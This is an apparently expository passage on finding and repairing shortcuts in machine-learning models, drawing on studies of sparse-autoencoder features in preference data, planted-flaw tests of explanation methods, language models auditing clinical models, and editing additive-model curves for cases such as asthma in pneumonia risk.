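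A feature's name can also be wrong. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined features that researchers had linked to reasoning because the features were more active in texts that contain reasoning. Many responded instead to wording typical of those texts. A researcher who names a feature from examples can therefore make the same mistake as a model that learns a shortcut.

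Comparing a feature with the model's errors can help show whether the feature deserves attention. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that shows example passages for each feature, the classifier's mistakes on texts where the feature is active, and a plot of how the predicted probabilities change with the feature's activation. The plot shows only an association, although it looks like a shape function. Other features may rise at the same time and cause the change.

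### What preference data reward

Researchers can also use sparse autoencoders to describe a dataset before training a model on it. Movva and colleagues applied them to seven datasets of human choices between chatbot answers. For each pair of answers, they subtracted one text embedding from the other, then trained an autoencoder with 32 features on the differences. About four features were active per pair. They had a language model name the features and used logistic regression to estimate how each one affected an answer's chance of being chosen when both answers were equally long.

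| Dataset | Feature of an answer | Change in win rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

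The datasets sometimes reward opposite behaviour. LMArena's raters often chose an unsafe answer over a correct refusal, while HH-RLHF's raters preferred responses that refused harmful requests. Mixing the two datasets gives the reward model conflicting signals.

The sustainability result shows how a real pattern could mislead a reward model. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the answers had brought up sustainability where it wasn't relevant. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation for the result, because most of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. But a reward model might learn to penalise the topic even when a user asks about it.

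The features captured a good part of what determined the raters' choices. They predicted those choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model given the full text. In a sample of 5,000 choices that raters had explained in writing, the explanation matched at least one active feature 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

The names are less certain than the predictions. Movva and colleagues kept a name if another language model, using the name alone, made judgements that correlated significantly with the feature on 300 pairs. With that many pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, though it explains only 3% of the variation. They recommend reading the underlying examples before acting on a name. They also excluded questions with objectively correct answers, because text embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer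 is right. The method could therefore miss raters' tendency to reward confident mistakes.

To test whether a feature was useful, the team reversed the labels of up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which raters had most clearly preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. Training reward models on the corrected data instead of the original raised their accuracy on a safety benchmark from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%), with no measurable decline in other abilities. The correction depends on the developers' view that refusing was right in those cases, which can't be determined from the data.

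Sparse autoencoders can also be applied to a trained reward model. Liu (2026), in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, studied models that reverse their preference when someone rephrases an answer without changing its meaning. The paper attributes these reversals to features that predict the ratings but change with the wording, and uses sparse autoencoders to isolate those features. Its method substantially reduced wrong preferences on tests of harmlessness and false statements without retraining the reward model. Rephrasing answers can reveal that a model relies on such a feature before anyone has identified it.

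## How often inspection finds a flaw

Most published accounts of inspection describe a flaw that somebody found, such as the asthma rule, the photographer's tag on the horse pictures or the heart rates of zero. Nobody writes a paper about a flaw that every reader missed, so these accounts can't show how often inspection works. To measure that, researchers need models whose flaws they already know, and the surest way to get such models is to plant the flaws themselves.

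### Counting hits and false alarms

To plant a flaw in an image model, an experimenter might print a hospital's initials on every X-ray with one label and train the model on the result. A second model, trained on the original images, serves as a control. People or a scoring rule then examine explanations of both models. If they raise an alarm for a share $h$ of flawed models and a share $a$ of sound ones, and a share $\pi$ of all models are flawed, then

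$$P(\text{flawed}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi h}{\pi h+(1-\pi)\,a}.$$

Suppose one model in ten is flawed, and inspection flags 90% of the flawed models and half of the sound ones. Only one in six flagged models is then flawed. A test that measured only the share of flawed models caught would not reveal this.

The experimenter also has to confirm that the model uses the planted feature. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this in models that estimate bone age from hand X-rays. They had added the tag "MGH" to the training X-rays of children before puberty. They then added the tag to untagged X-rays that the model had put in other age groups, and measured what share moved to the pre-puberty group. They called the model flawed if more than 85% moved, and normal if fewer than 10% moved for this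 and every other planted feature.

### Heat maps when nobody knows the flaw

Adebayo and colleagues planted three features (a tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. For the tag, they compared each heat map with an ideal map that marks only the tag. Their similarity index is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows results for two of the four heat-map methods they tested, all on images that contained the tag.

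| Images | Method | Model relies on the tag | Model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hands | Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knees | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knees | Guided Backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs | Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag when the model relied on it, but they also tended to mark it when the model did not rely on it. For the dogs, the normal model's gradient maps were slightly closer to the ideal map than the flawed model's, so a viewer could learn almost nothing from a bright tag about whether the model relied on it. For the blurred background, no method reliably showed the flaw.

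A developer who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at images without one. On such images, the similarity between the flawed and the normal model's maps was 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. The team concludes that the maps don't reveal an unknown flaw, although by its own scale a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, so most of the maps did differ. But the developer has no normal version of the model to compare, and two normal models might differ just as much. Using a different measure, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) similarly found that explanations often contain substantial information about a model's reliance on a planted artefact, but often in a form that people can't perceive.

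Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a model before, and some received a warning about possible spurious features. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
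|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes. People rejected the flawed model only when they had both TCAV and a warning. Explanations had a slight effect even without a warning, as heat maps and TCAV lowered the median rating of the flawed model by one point. But a median of 3 means indecision, and an undecided reviewer may let a flawed model through. The warning made TCAV users more cautious about both models and did not change the gap between the two ratings.

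Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, tested whether a model designed to be interpretable makes planted flaws easier to see than a post-hoc explanation does. They trained models to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training films and the same share of the positive test films. The AUC rose with that share and almost reached 1 at 100%, so relying on the flaw raised the test score.

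Each explanation's score was the share of the artefact's pixels that fell within the brightest 10% of the heat map. A map that covers the whole artefact scores 1, and a random map scores about 0.1. Each test used up to 100 films, all with predictions that flipped when the artefact was added.

Five post-hoc methods were used to explain a standard network. The best was SHAP, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. It did extremely well on the tag but poorly on the bright lines. Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network relied on the artefact, which is consistent with the false alarms in the earlier study. The interpretable network, Attri-Net, draws a map for each disease and bases its prediction on that map. It had the best balance across the three artefacts, and in the example films it was the only method that showed the bright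 lines clearly.

This is modest support for interpretable image models, since Sun and colleagues tested only one. The scoring rule also used the artefact's known location, so the test doesn't show whether someone who hadn't been warned about it would notice the highlighted area and recognise it as a problem.

### Data scientists with planted problems

An additive model needs no separate explanation, but a person still has to read its curves correctly. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave each of 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Six saw the curves of an additive model, and five saw SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model. Both models were about 90% accurate.

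The team had altered the data to create several common problems and asked a question about each. It counted a problem as found if the person expressed any confusion, suspicion or wish for more testing.

| Problem | People who found it |
|---|---|
| Age replaced by the mean, 38, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Federal employment split among three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
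| Working hours divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 used for present-day predictions | 10 of 11 |
| Too few misclassified cases to suggest improvements | 8 of 11 |

The average participant found about 2.5 of the six problems. The last two problems raise that average, but finding them depended less on reading a curve. One question, for example, asked directly whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today. On the first four problems, participants noticed something odd in a plot 11 times out of a possible 44.

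The imputed ages made the prediction jump at age 38. One user of the additive model saw the jump and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user ran a separate statistical test on age, found that the result matched the plot, and gave the highest possible confidence rating. The result was bound to match because the test used the same altered data. Confidence was generally high, averaging 5.6 out of 7 for understanding the plots.

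Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw plots with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. They had less confidence in the model than the rest did, but they were no more likely to voice suspicion about it and rated it just as ready for use. Across all groups, about two thirds gave a favourable rating.

People who used the additive model read the plots more accurately and with less effort than those who used SHAP. This comparison deserves some caution because some of the researchers had also developed the additive-model software, and the two tools explained different models. The study's more important finding was unfavorable to both tools.

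### A story for every curve

Some participants explained the rearranged plots as readily as the real ones. One who saw a rearranged plot found it sensible that being white, married, college-educated and employed full-time in a private job indicates a high income. Another, who saw a real plot, reasoned that widowed people earn more because they are more likely to inherit. A doctor can similarly explain a risk that rises with a test result by saying that the illness is worse, and one that falls by saying that sicker patients get better care.

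The formula for alarms shows that such a story is weak evidence of a treatment effect. Suppose half the odd shapes in a set of curves reflect treatment and half are accidents. A clever reader can find a treatment story for 90% of the treatment effects and 80% of the accidents. Hearing a story then raises the probability of a treatment effect from 50% to only 53%.

Error bars, refits and outside data can each rule out one rival explanation of a curve. A curve that passes all three checks is probably a stable pattern, but several explanations of its cause may remain.

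The reader can choose between these explanations by checking where their predictions differ. If people's careers peaked at 38, those aged 37 and 39 should also earn well. If somebody had filled in missing ages with the average, 38 should be the average of the recorded ages, and the file should contain too many people of exactly that age. Anyone with the data can count them in a minute. Sketching the expected curve before looking at the real one also makes it harder for readers to accept whatever appears.

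### Language models as readers

A large model may have hundreds of curves, and few experts have time to study them all. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (2023), Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues therefore gave the task to GPT-4. They converted each curve of a pneumonia EBM into a list of intervals, scores and error bars, had GPT-4 summarise one curve at a time, and then asked it to rank the surprises across the summaries.

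GPT-4 picked out six inputs, including sodium and creatinine. Earlier work had linked the drop in risk at high values of these two to treatment. For creatinine, GPT-4 gave two possible explanations: too few patients had high values, or those patients received more aggressive care. Both are reasonable, but a language model can produce similar hypotheses for almost any curve. The six inputs didn't include asthma, although it is the best-known flaw in these data.

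GPT-4 also made mistakes in reading the curves. It noted that the albumin curve included impossible negative values, then described a rise in risk up to 2.1, which Lengerich and colleagues could interpret in three ways, one of them an effect of missing values stored as zero. In another answer, GPT-4 converted the age score of an 82-year-old, +0.29, directly into a 57.2% risk of death. The paper calls this answer correct, but both GPT-4 and the people checking it misread the curve. The age curve is centred on zero, so the score has to be added to the baseline. With about 11% of patients dying, the risk for an otherwise average 82-year-old is about 14%.

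Language models may also recognise a dataset from papers about it. Such papers were public for the pneumonia records, although the records themselves never were. When asked for surprises without being given a model, GPT-3.5 invented five, with explanations, while GPT-4 replied that it had no curves to read.

In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4's answers came from the curves or from memory. They swapped the scores for men and women in a model of who survived the Titanic. GPT-4 reported that being male improved the chance of survival, as the altered curve showed, and called this counterintuitive. When they turned every curve upside down in a model of a flower dataset, GPT-4's description changed to match. In simpler tasks, GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves, while GPT-3.5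 read 3 values correctly and found the largest jump in 9 curves. These tests suggest that GPT-4 usually read the curves it was given, but two altered models are too few to show how often it relies on memory.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) ran a blinded test with a much newer system, GPT-6 Astra. It could only send invented patients to a model and receive predictions, and it never saw any curves. They trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial, four to predict death and four to predict death or dependency, and then made 24 flawed copies. In some copies, the predicted log odds were too low by 1 for patients who met two or three conditions. In others, the effect of a known risk factor was reversed, or risk jumped at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before entering the trial.

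GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on a model always agreed, so the evidence amounts to 23 successes on 24 models. The flaw GPT-6 Astra missed was the smallest reversal, which affected a factor that originally added 0.29 to the log odds. A script the team had written to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24.

False alarms were common. In 21 of 24 runs on the unaltered models, the audit listed at least one problem, and the average was 17 per run. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test the team had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small steps in the model, and 15% of all checkable reports described something the team could not find in the model.

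The planted flaw was nearly always first on the list, but a user doesn't know beforehand whether a model has a serious flaw. Suppose one model in ten does, and a hospital looks only at the first problem in each audit. At the rates in this test, about 11% of those problems would be serious flaws. The share would rise to about 30% if the hospital first checked each claim with further queries, as the team's program did.

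Liu and Yang also asked GPT-6 Astra for relationships that a doctor would not expect, and tested 601 of them on patients who joined the trial later. Only 11% held up, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. A simple regression scan did as well as the language model once the relationships from both had passed a check on the training data. GPT-6 Astra may have been trained on the trial's published results, but if so, they helped little. Even the relationships that held up could reflect how data were recorded in the trial, because the later patients came from the same trial.

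### The flaws that readers find

The high hit rate in the stroke test applies only to large flaws of three kinds, all named in the instructions. Every planted flaw also contradicted medical knowledge or common sense. A leak that fits what doctors expect, such as the angina diagnosis in the heart-attack survey, would be harder to find. Liu and Yang planted no such flaw, and the image studies didn't include one either.

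The tests suggest that people are most likely to find a flaw when they can see it, it affects one input, and it contradicts what they expect. A hospital tag is easier to find than a blurred background, and a jump in one curve is easier to find than an effect divided among several. Software can also find flaws that involve several inputs, since GPT-6 Astra and the script both found every subgroup defined by a combination of inputs. People don't always find a flaw even when it meets all three conditions. The jump at age 38 met them, but seven of the eleven data scientists raised no concern about it.

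## Repairing the model or the data

A developer who has found a flaw can edit the finished model, retrain it on altered data, have it predict a different quantity, or change how people collect the records. Editing the model takes minutes but leaves the cause in place. Changing the collection process can remove the cause, but gathering enough new records may take years.

### Editing a curve

In an additive model, a developer can change one term without changing the others. Caruana and colleagues propose either setting the asthma term in the pneumonia model to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

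If a curve falls where it should rise, software can find the closest curve that never falls. It merges neighbouring bins that are in the wrong order and gives them their average score, weighted by the number of patients. If a curve gives +0.8 to 100 patients with moderately high creatinine and +0.4 to 100 patients with very high creatinine, the software gives both groups +0.6. This raises the predicted risk of the second group but lowers that of the first, who may already be getting too little treatment. Raising the second group's score to +0.8 by hand would avoid lowering the first group's.

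*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program for editing a model's curves on screen. The user selects part of a curve and can force it to rise or fall, replace it with a straight line, level it with a neighbouring bin or set it to zero. The program shows how the edit changes accuracy for all patients, for those in the selected part, or for a group such as women. It also saves every version with a note, so that users can record their reasons and undo edits.

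The team used GAM Changer to set the pneumonia model's asthma term to zero and to level the age curve where it dropped after 100. The second edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded and lowered accuracy by 0.0004, because the edited model misclassified two more survivors as deaths. Those two errors amount to 7% of the affected patients but barely change the overall score. Chen and colleagues make the same point about repairs for missing values, which affect few patients but may be critical for them.

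A physician on Wang's team edited another model, which predicts whether a child will receive treatment for sepsis. In records of 26,564 children, the predicted risk dipped between 103 and 104 °F (39.4 and 40 °C), perhaps because doctors first waited to see whether drugs would bring the fever down. The physician levelled the dip. The physician also gave very low blood pressures a high risk, although the most extreme readings were probably errors, because a missed case seemed worse than a false alarm. Wang and colleagues would edit a model for prostate cancer screening differently, because false alarms are the greater danger there. Neither edit to the sepsis model changes the label, which records treatment, so if doctors failed to treat some children with sepsis, the model still learned from them as negative cases.

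Researchers also edit additive models outside medicine. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) uses an EBM to find the tops of strong storms in satellite images, and adjusts the model's curves without retraining so that they agree with physics.

### Why deleting the column is worse

In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana recommends keeping inputs such as asthma during training, so that the model learns the full bias, and then editing the terms. He advises against deleting the asthma column before training, though that may seem simpler.

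A small example shows why. Of 1,000 patients with pneumonia, 100 have asthma. Eighty of these 100 wheeze, as do 90 of the other 900. Wheezing adds 2 percentage points to the risk of death, while the better care that patients with asthma receive subtracts 6. To keep the sums simple, the model adds percentage points instead of log odds.

| Patients | Number | Recorded risk | Trained without asthma | Asthma term zeroed after training | Asthmatics given the others' score |
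|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, wheezing | 80 | 6% | 9.2% | 11.4% | 12% |
| Asthma, no wheezing | 20 | 4% | 9.9% | 9.4% | 10% |
| No asthma, wheezing | 90 | 12% | 9.2% | 11.4% | 12% |
| No asthma, no wheezing | 810 | 10% | 9.9% | 9.4% | 10% |

Without the asthma column, the model attributes part of asthma's effect to wheezing. Nearly half the wheezing patients are well-treated asthmatics, so wheezing now appears to lower the risk. The predicted risk for wheezing patients without asthma falls from 12% to 9.2%, so deleting the column has spread the error to them. The model could also attribute part of the effect to chronic lung disease, another input in the pneumonia data.

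Training with the asthma column keeps the effect in the asthma term, where the developer can remove it. Setting that term to zero gives everyone the average asthma score. Because that average includes the well-treated asthmatics, every prediction for non-asthmatics is then slightly too low. Giving asthmatics the same score as non-asthmatics avoids this. But 12% may still be too low for a wheezing asthmatic who gets no special care, and the records can't show by how much.

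In this example, retraining without the 100 asthmatics gives the same predictions as the last column. The same approach wouldn't work for the falling creatinine curve, because the developer would have to leave out everyone with very high creatinine. Caruana and colleagues mention relabeling every asthmatic as having died as another possible repair for the 1990s neural networks, but they call it unfortunate because it would confuse care with death.

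Editing after training works less well when an effect is spread across several terms. An EBM tends to divide an effect among correlated inputs, so the wheezing curve may include some of the false protective effect of asthma even when the asthma column is present. Any pair terms that include asthma need editing too. Caruana's advice is also hard to follow when a dataset has more inputs than anyone can inspect. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, used software to choose 80 of 1,423 curves for physicians to inspect. The researchers acknowledge that this selection may have removed inputs that would have revealed a problem.

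### Editing the effect of sex

Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared editing with other repairs in their heart-attack survey, after removing the leaky inputs. They flagged everyone above a single risk threshold, chosen so that the model would detect at least 85% of past heart attacks. The EBM detected 75.4% of women's heart attacks and 89.0% of men's. The gap averaged 12.8 percentage points over five random splits, and a boosted-tree model had almost the same gap.

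The team tried halving all the terms that involved sex, setting them to zero, and setting them to zero while adding a constant to the score for each sex. They also tried separate thresholds for men and women, and retraining with weights that made sex and heart attacks unrelated in the training data. In the table, the positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have had a heart attack.

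| Repair | Gap in detection | Gap in false alarms | Gap in positive predictive value | Healthy people not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.128 | 0.141 | 0.038 | 67.9% |
| Sex terms halved | 0.041 | 0.042 | 0.062 | 67.0% |
| Sex terms set to zero | 0.043 | 0.064 | 0.083 | 64.8% |
| Set to zero, constant added for each sex | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.070 | 66.4% |
| Separate thresholds | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.070 | 66.3% |
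| Reweighted and retrained | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.069 | 66.2% |

Setting the sex terms to zero reduced the detection gap only to 0.043, probably because it overcorrected and made the model miss a larger share of men's heart attacks than of women's. Bin Tareaf and colleagues instead conclude that other inputs act as stand-ins for sex and account for most of the disparity. But the table gives the gaps without a direction, and halving the terms had already reduced the detection gap to 0.041. As the terms shrank further, the gap in positive predictive value rose from 0.062 to 0.083, passing 0.070, the value at which men and women had nearly equal detection rates.

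Adding a constant to women's scores flags the same women as lowering their threshold by that amount, which explains why the two repairs had similar results. Separate thresholds closed the gap without any change to the sex terms. The edit's advantage is that anyone can see it in the model and in a log of changes. The experiment doesn't test Caruana's advice about deleting columns, because the team never trained a model without the sex column.

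The gap in positive predictive value widened because men report more heart attacks. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 men and 40 of 1,000 women have had one, and that the model detects 85% of cases and wrongly flags 34% of healthy people in both groups. Then 68 of the 381 flagged men are cases (18%), compared with 34 of the 360 flagged women (9%). When the groups have different rates of heart attacks, an imperfect model can't equalise all three measures, so someone has to decide which matters most.

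Closing the gap between men and women caused about 15 extra false alarms per 1,000 healthy people. Separate thresholds reduced the gap between age groups from 0.597 to 0.073, but they caused about 125 extra false alarms per 1,000 healthy people, as the share of healthy people not flagged fell from 68.4% to 55.9%. All these figures use reported diagnoses, so a woman whose heart attack no doctor recognised counts as healthy.

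### Retraining image and text models

An image network has no asthma curve to redraw, so developers usually retrain it. They can first balance the groups in the training data. In the invented example of two hospitals, pneumonia was present in 340 of 1,000 X-rays from hospital A and 10 of 1,000 from hospital B. A developer can weight the X-rays so that pneumonia makes up 17.5% of each hospital's total. Each X-ray with pneumonia then counts as 0.51 X-rays if it comes from A and 17.5 if it comes from B.

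The 10 films from B now carry as much weight as the 340 from A. If six of the ten happen to show a chest tube, the network may learn to rely on tubes instead of hospitals. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) describe this problem in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. When a model relies on several shortcuts, removing one can strengthen another. Deleting the contradictions containing "no" from SNLI had a similar effect.

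Balancing several features at once quickly becomes impractical. With a yes-or-no label and three yes-or-no features, such as hospital, chest tube and sex, the developer has to balance 16 groups. Reweighting cannot help if one of these groups is empty, as in the COVID-19 data, where all the positive films came from one source.

Another method is to retrain only the network's last layer, which turns the embedding into a prediction. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, $e_1$ for fluid around the lungs and $e_2$ for sex, and the last layer computes $e_1+2e_2$. Retraining that layer on cases where sex and disease are unrelated should move the weight on $e_2$ towards zero. This needs fewer cases than retraining the whole network, but it works only if the embedding contains enough information about the disease.

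Protserov and colleagues tried last-layer retraining on their model of safe and dangerous zones in gallbladder surgery. It did not make the predictions more consistent when only the instruments moved (the average consistency was 0.872, compared with 0.873 before), possibly because the method needs data without the shortcut and surgeons' habits affected the whole dataset. MARG-CTRL, which changes the training objective, raised the average to 0.897. Pasting two instruments into each training image raised it to 0.908 and improved consistency in 19 of the 23 clips.

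The team tested its repairs for instruments and lighting separately, so the results don't show whether reducing a model's reliance on instruments increases its reliance on lighting. A developer who reduces a model's reliance on one shortcut should therefore repeat the tests for the others.

### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

Instead of the risk under usual care, a developer can estimate the risk under one particular treatment if the records show which treatment each patient received and why. Write $Y^a$ for the outcome if a patient with inputs $x$ receives treatment $a$, and $s$ for the severity that guided the doctors' choice. Then

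$$P(Y^a=1\mid x)=\sum_s P(s\mid x)\,P(Y=1\mid x,s,a),$$

provided that severity was the only remaining reason for the choice and that some patients at every level of severity received treatment $a$.

Suppose that 100 of 200 asthmatics with pneumonia have severe cases. Doctors send 90 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones to intensive care. On the ordinary ward, 4 of the 10 severe patients and 4 of the 80 mild patients die. The death rate on the ward is 8/90, or 8.9%, but most ward patients have mild cases. Because half of the 200 patients have severe cases, the estimated death rate if all of them stayed on the ward would be half of 40% plus half of 5%, or 22.5%.

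The estimate is imprecise because it depends on only ten severe patients, four of whom died. The true death rate for severe cases could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The calculation isn't possible for the pneumonia data because they don't include treatment.

### Changing how people collect the data

Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to obtain cleaner data. But hospitals can often improve their records without changing treatment. They can store the time of each treatment and the reason for it, and use separate codes for "normal" and "not measured".

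Checking a small random sample can also help. Suppose staff look up the true heart rates of 300 randomly chosen patients whose records contain a zero, and all 300 are normal. They can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the zeros stand for an abnormal rate. The developer would then have evidence for redrawing the heart-rate curve, instead of relying on an assumption.

New recording practices don't correct old records, and combining old and new data can create another trace of how the data were collected. If a hospital changes its laboratory equipment while a disease becomes more common, a model can use the type of result the equipment produces to predict the disease. The developer should therefore record when each change happened.

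### Testing by time or site

Splitting data by time can expose changes in how people record the data. Hegselmann and colleagues used intensive-care records from 2006 to 2019 to predict which patients would return within three days, and kept the most recent years for validation and final testing. While inspecting the model, they saw from the distribution of blood-clotting times that the measurement procedure had changed since 2019. They removed all five curves based on this test from the model because they no longer applied to new patients. A random split would have mixed old and new results in both the training and test data.

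A fall in a model's overall score doesn't show which input needs repair, so *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) calculates how much each input adds to or subtracts from the model's error. The paper's model, which predicted how long hospital procedures would take, was trained on one year of data and tested on the next three. An input for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, reduced the error at first but eventually increased it.

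To test by site, a developer can train on all hospitals but one, test on the one left out, and repeat for each hospital. This shows how much the model depends on local practices. Like any external validation, it can't reveal dependence on a practice that all the hospitals share.

### How to judge a repair

A correct repair can lower the score on the original test set. In the wheezing example, 5.6 of the 100 asthmatics die on average, and the unedited model predicts that number. After the repair in the last column of the table, the model predicts 11.6. A test on patients from the same hospital would therefore favour the unedited model, even though using its predictions to decide whom to send home would be dangerous. A mistaken edit could also lower the score.

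The original test set can still be used to check predictions for patients whom the repair shouldn't affect. In the example, the predictions for non-asthmatics should still match their recorded death rates of 10% and 12%. They do after that repair, but not if the developer deletes the asthma column. A developer should report accuracy separately for the patients whose predictions were meant to change and for everyone else.

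A higher score after an edit can also mislead. Hegselmann's team removed 18 of the 85 terms in their model, and the AUC rose from 0.646 to 0.680. They take this as a sign that the edited model generalises better. But the model had scored 0.681 before they added five pair terms, which were all among the 18 they removed. Removing the other 13 terms left the AUC almost unchanged, so the improvement probably came from dropping the pair terms. The team also tested the approach on records from Boston, but they retrained the model on them, so this didn't test the edited curves.

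The best evidence for an edit comes from outside the flawed records. A laboratory can confirm that it changed a procedure, or a developer can use data from another hospital to see what happens without the flaw. For images, a developer can change only the suspected cue and check that the prediction stays the same. The developer also needs to test accuracy, because a model that marked the same zone in every image would pass the first test. Wang and colleagues consider accuracy on training and test data less important than performance in the intended use, and planned to monitor their edited sepsis model in a large hospital.

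No such evidence shows the right score for the asthma term. Setting it to zero is a precaution, and the notes on the edit should describe it as one.

### Who should make the edit

Experts can disagree about whether to change the same curve. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to edit a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. The predicted chance of repayment rose as debt went from 0% to 3% of income. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because people with almost no debt may have little experience with loans. Two of those five still raised the score for low debt, one because they thought people shouldn't get a lower score for having no debt. Another kept the pattern, and a fourth wanted to consult a finance expert first. One participant warned that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

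Hegselmann's team consisted of two senior physicians and the model's developer. Before they started, they agreed to look for four kinds of problems: unfair differences in care, artefacts of data collection, conflict with medical knowledge, and curves that nobody could interpret. The inspection took four hours. They found problems in 33 of the 85 terms and removed 18. They kept the other 15 because the problems seemed unclear or unlikely to affect many patients. They found it hard to decide which terms to remove and expect that other reviewers would often decide differently.

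An edit therefore needs at least a developer, someone who knows how the records were produced, and someone who understands the decision the model will support. For a high-stakes model, two such teams could edit it separately and compare the two versions' predictions for the affected patients. Someone outside both teams should approve the result, since Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GAM Changer's safeguards can't guarantee that edits won't be biased or malicious. The developer should also keep the unedited model and record what each version is for, because an insurer may still need the original asthma score.
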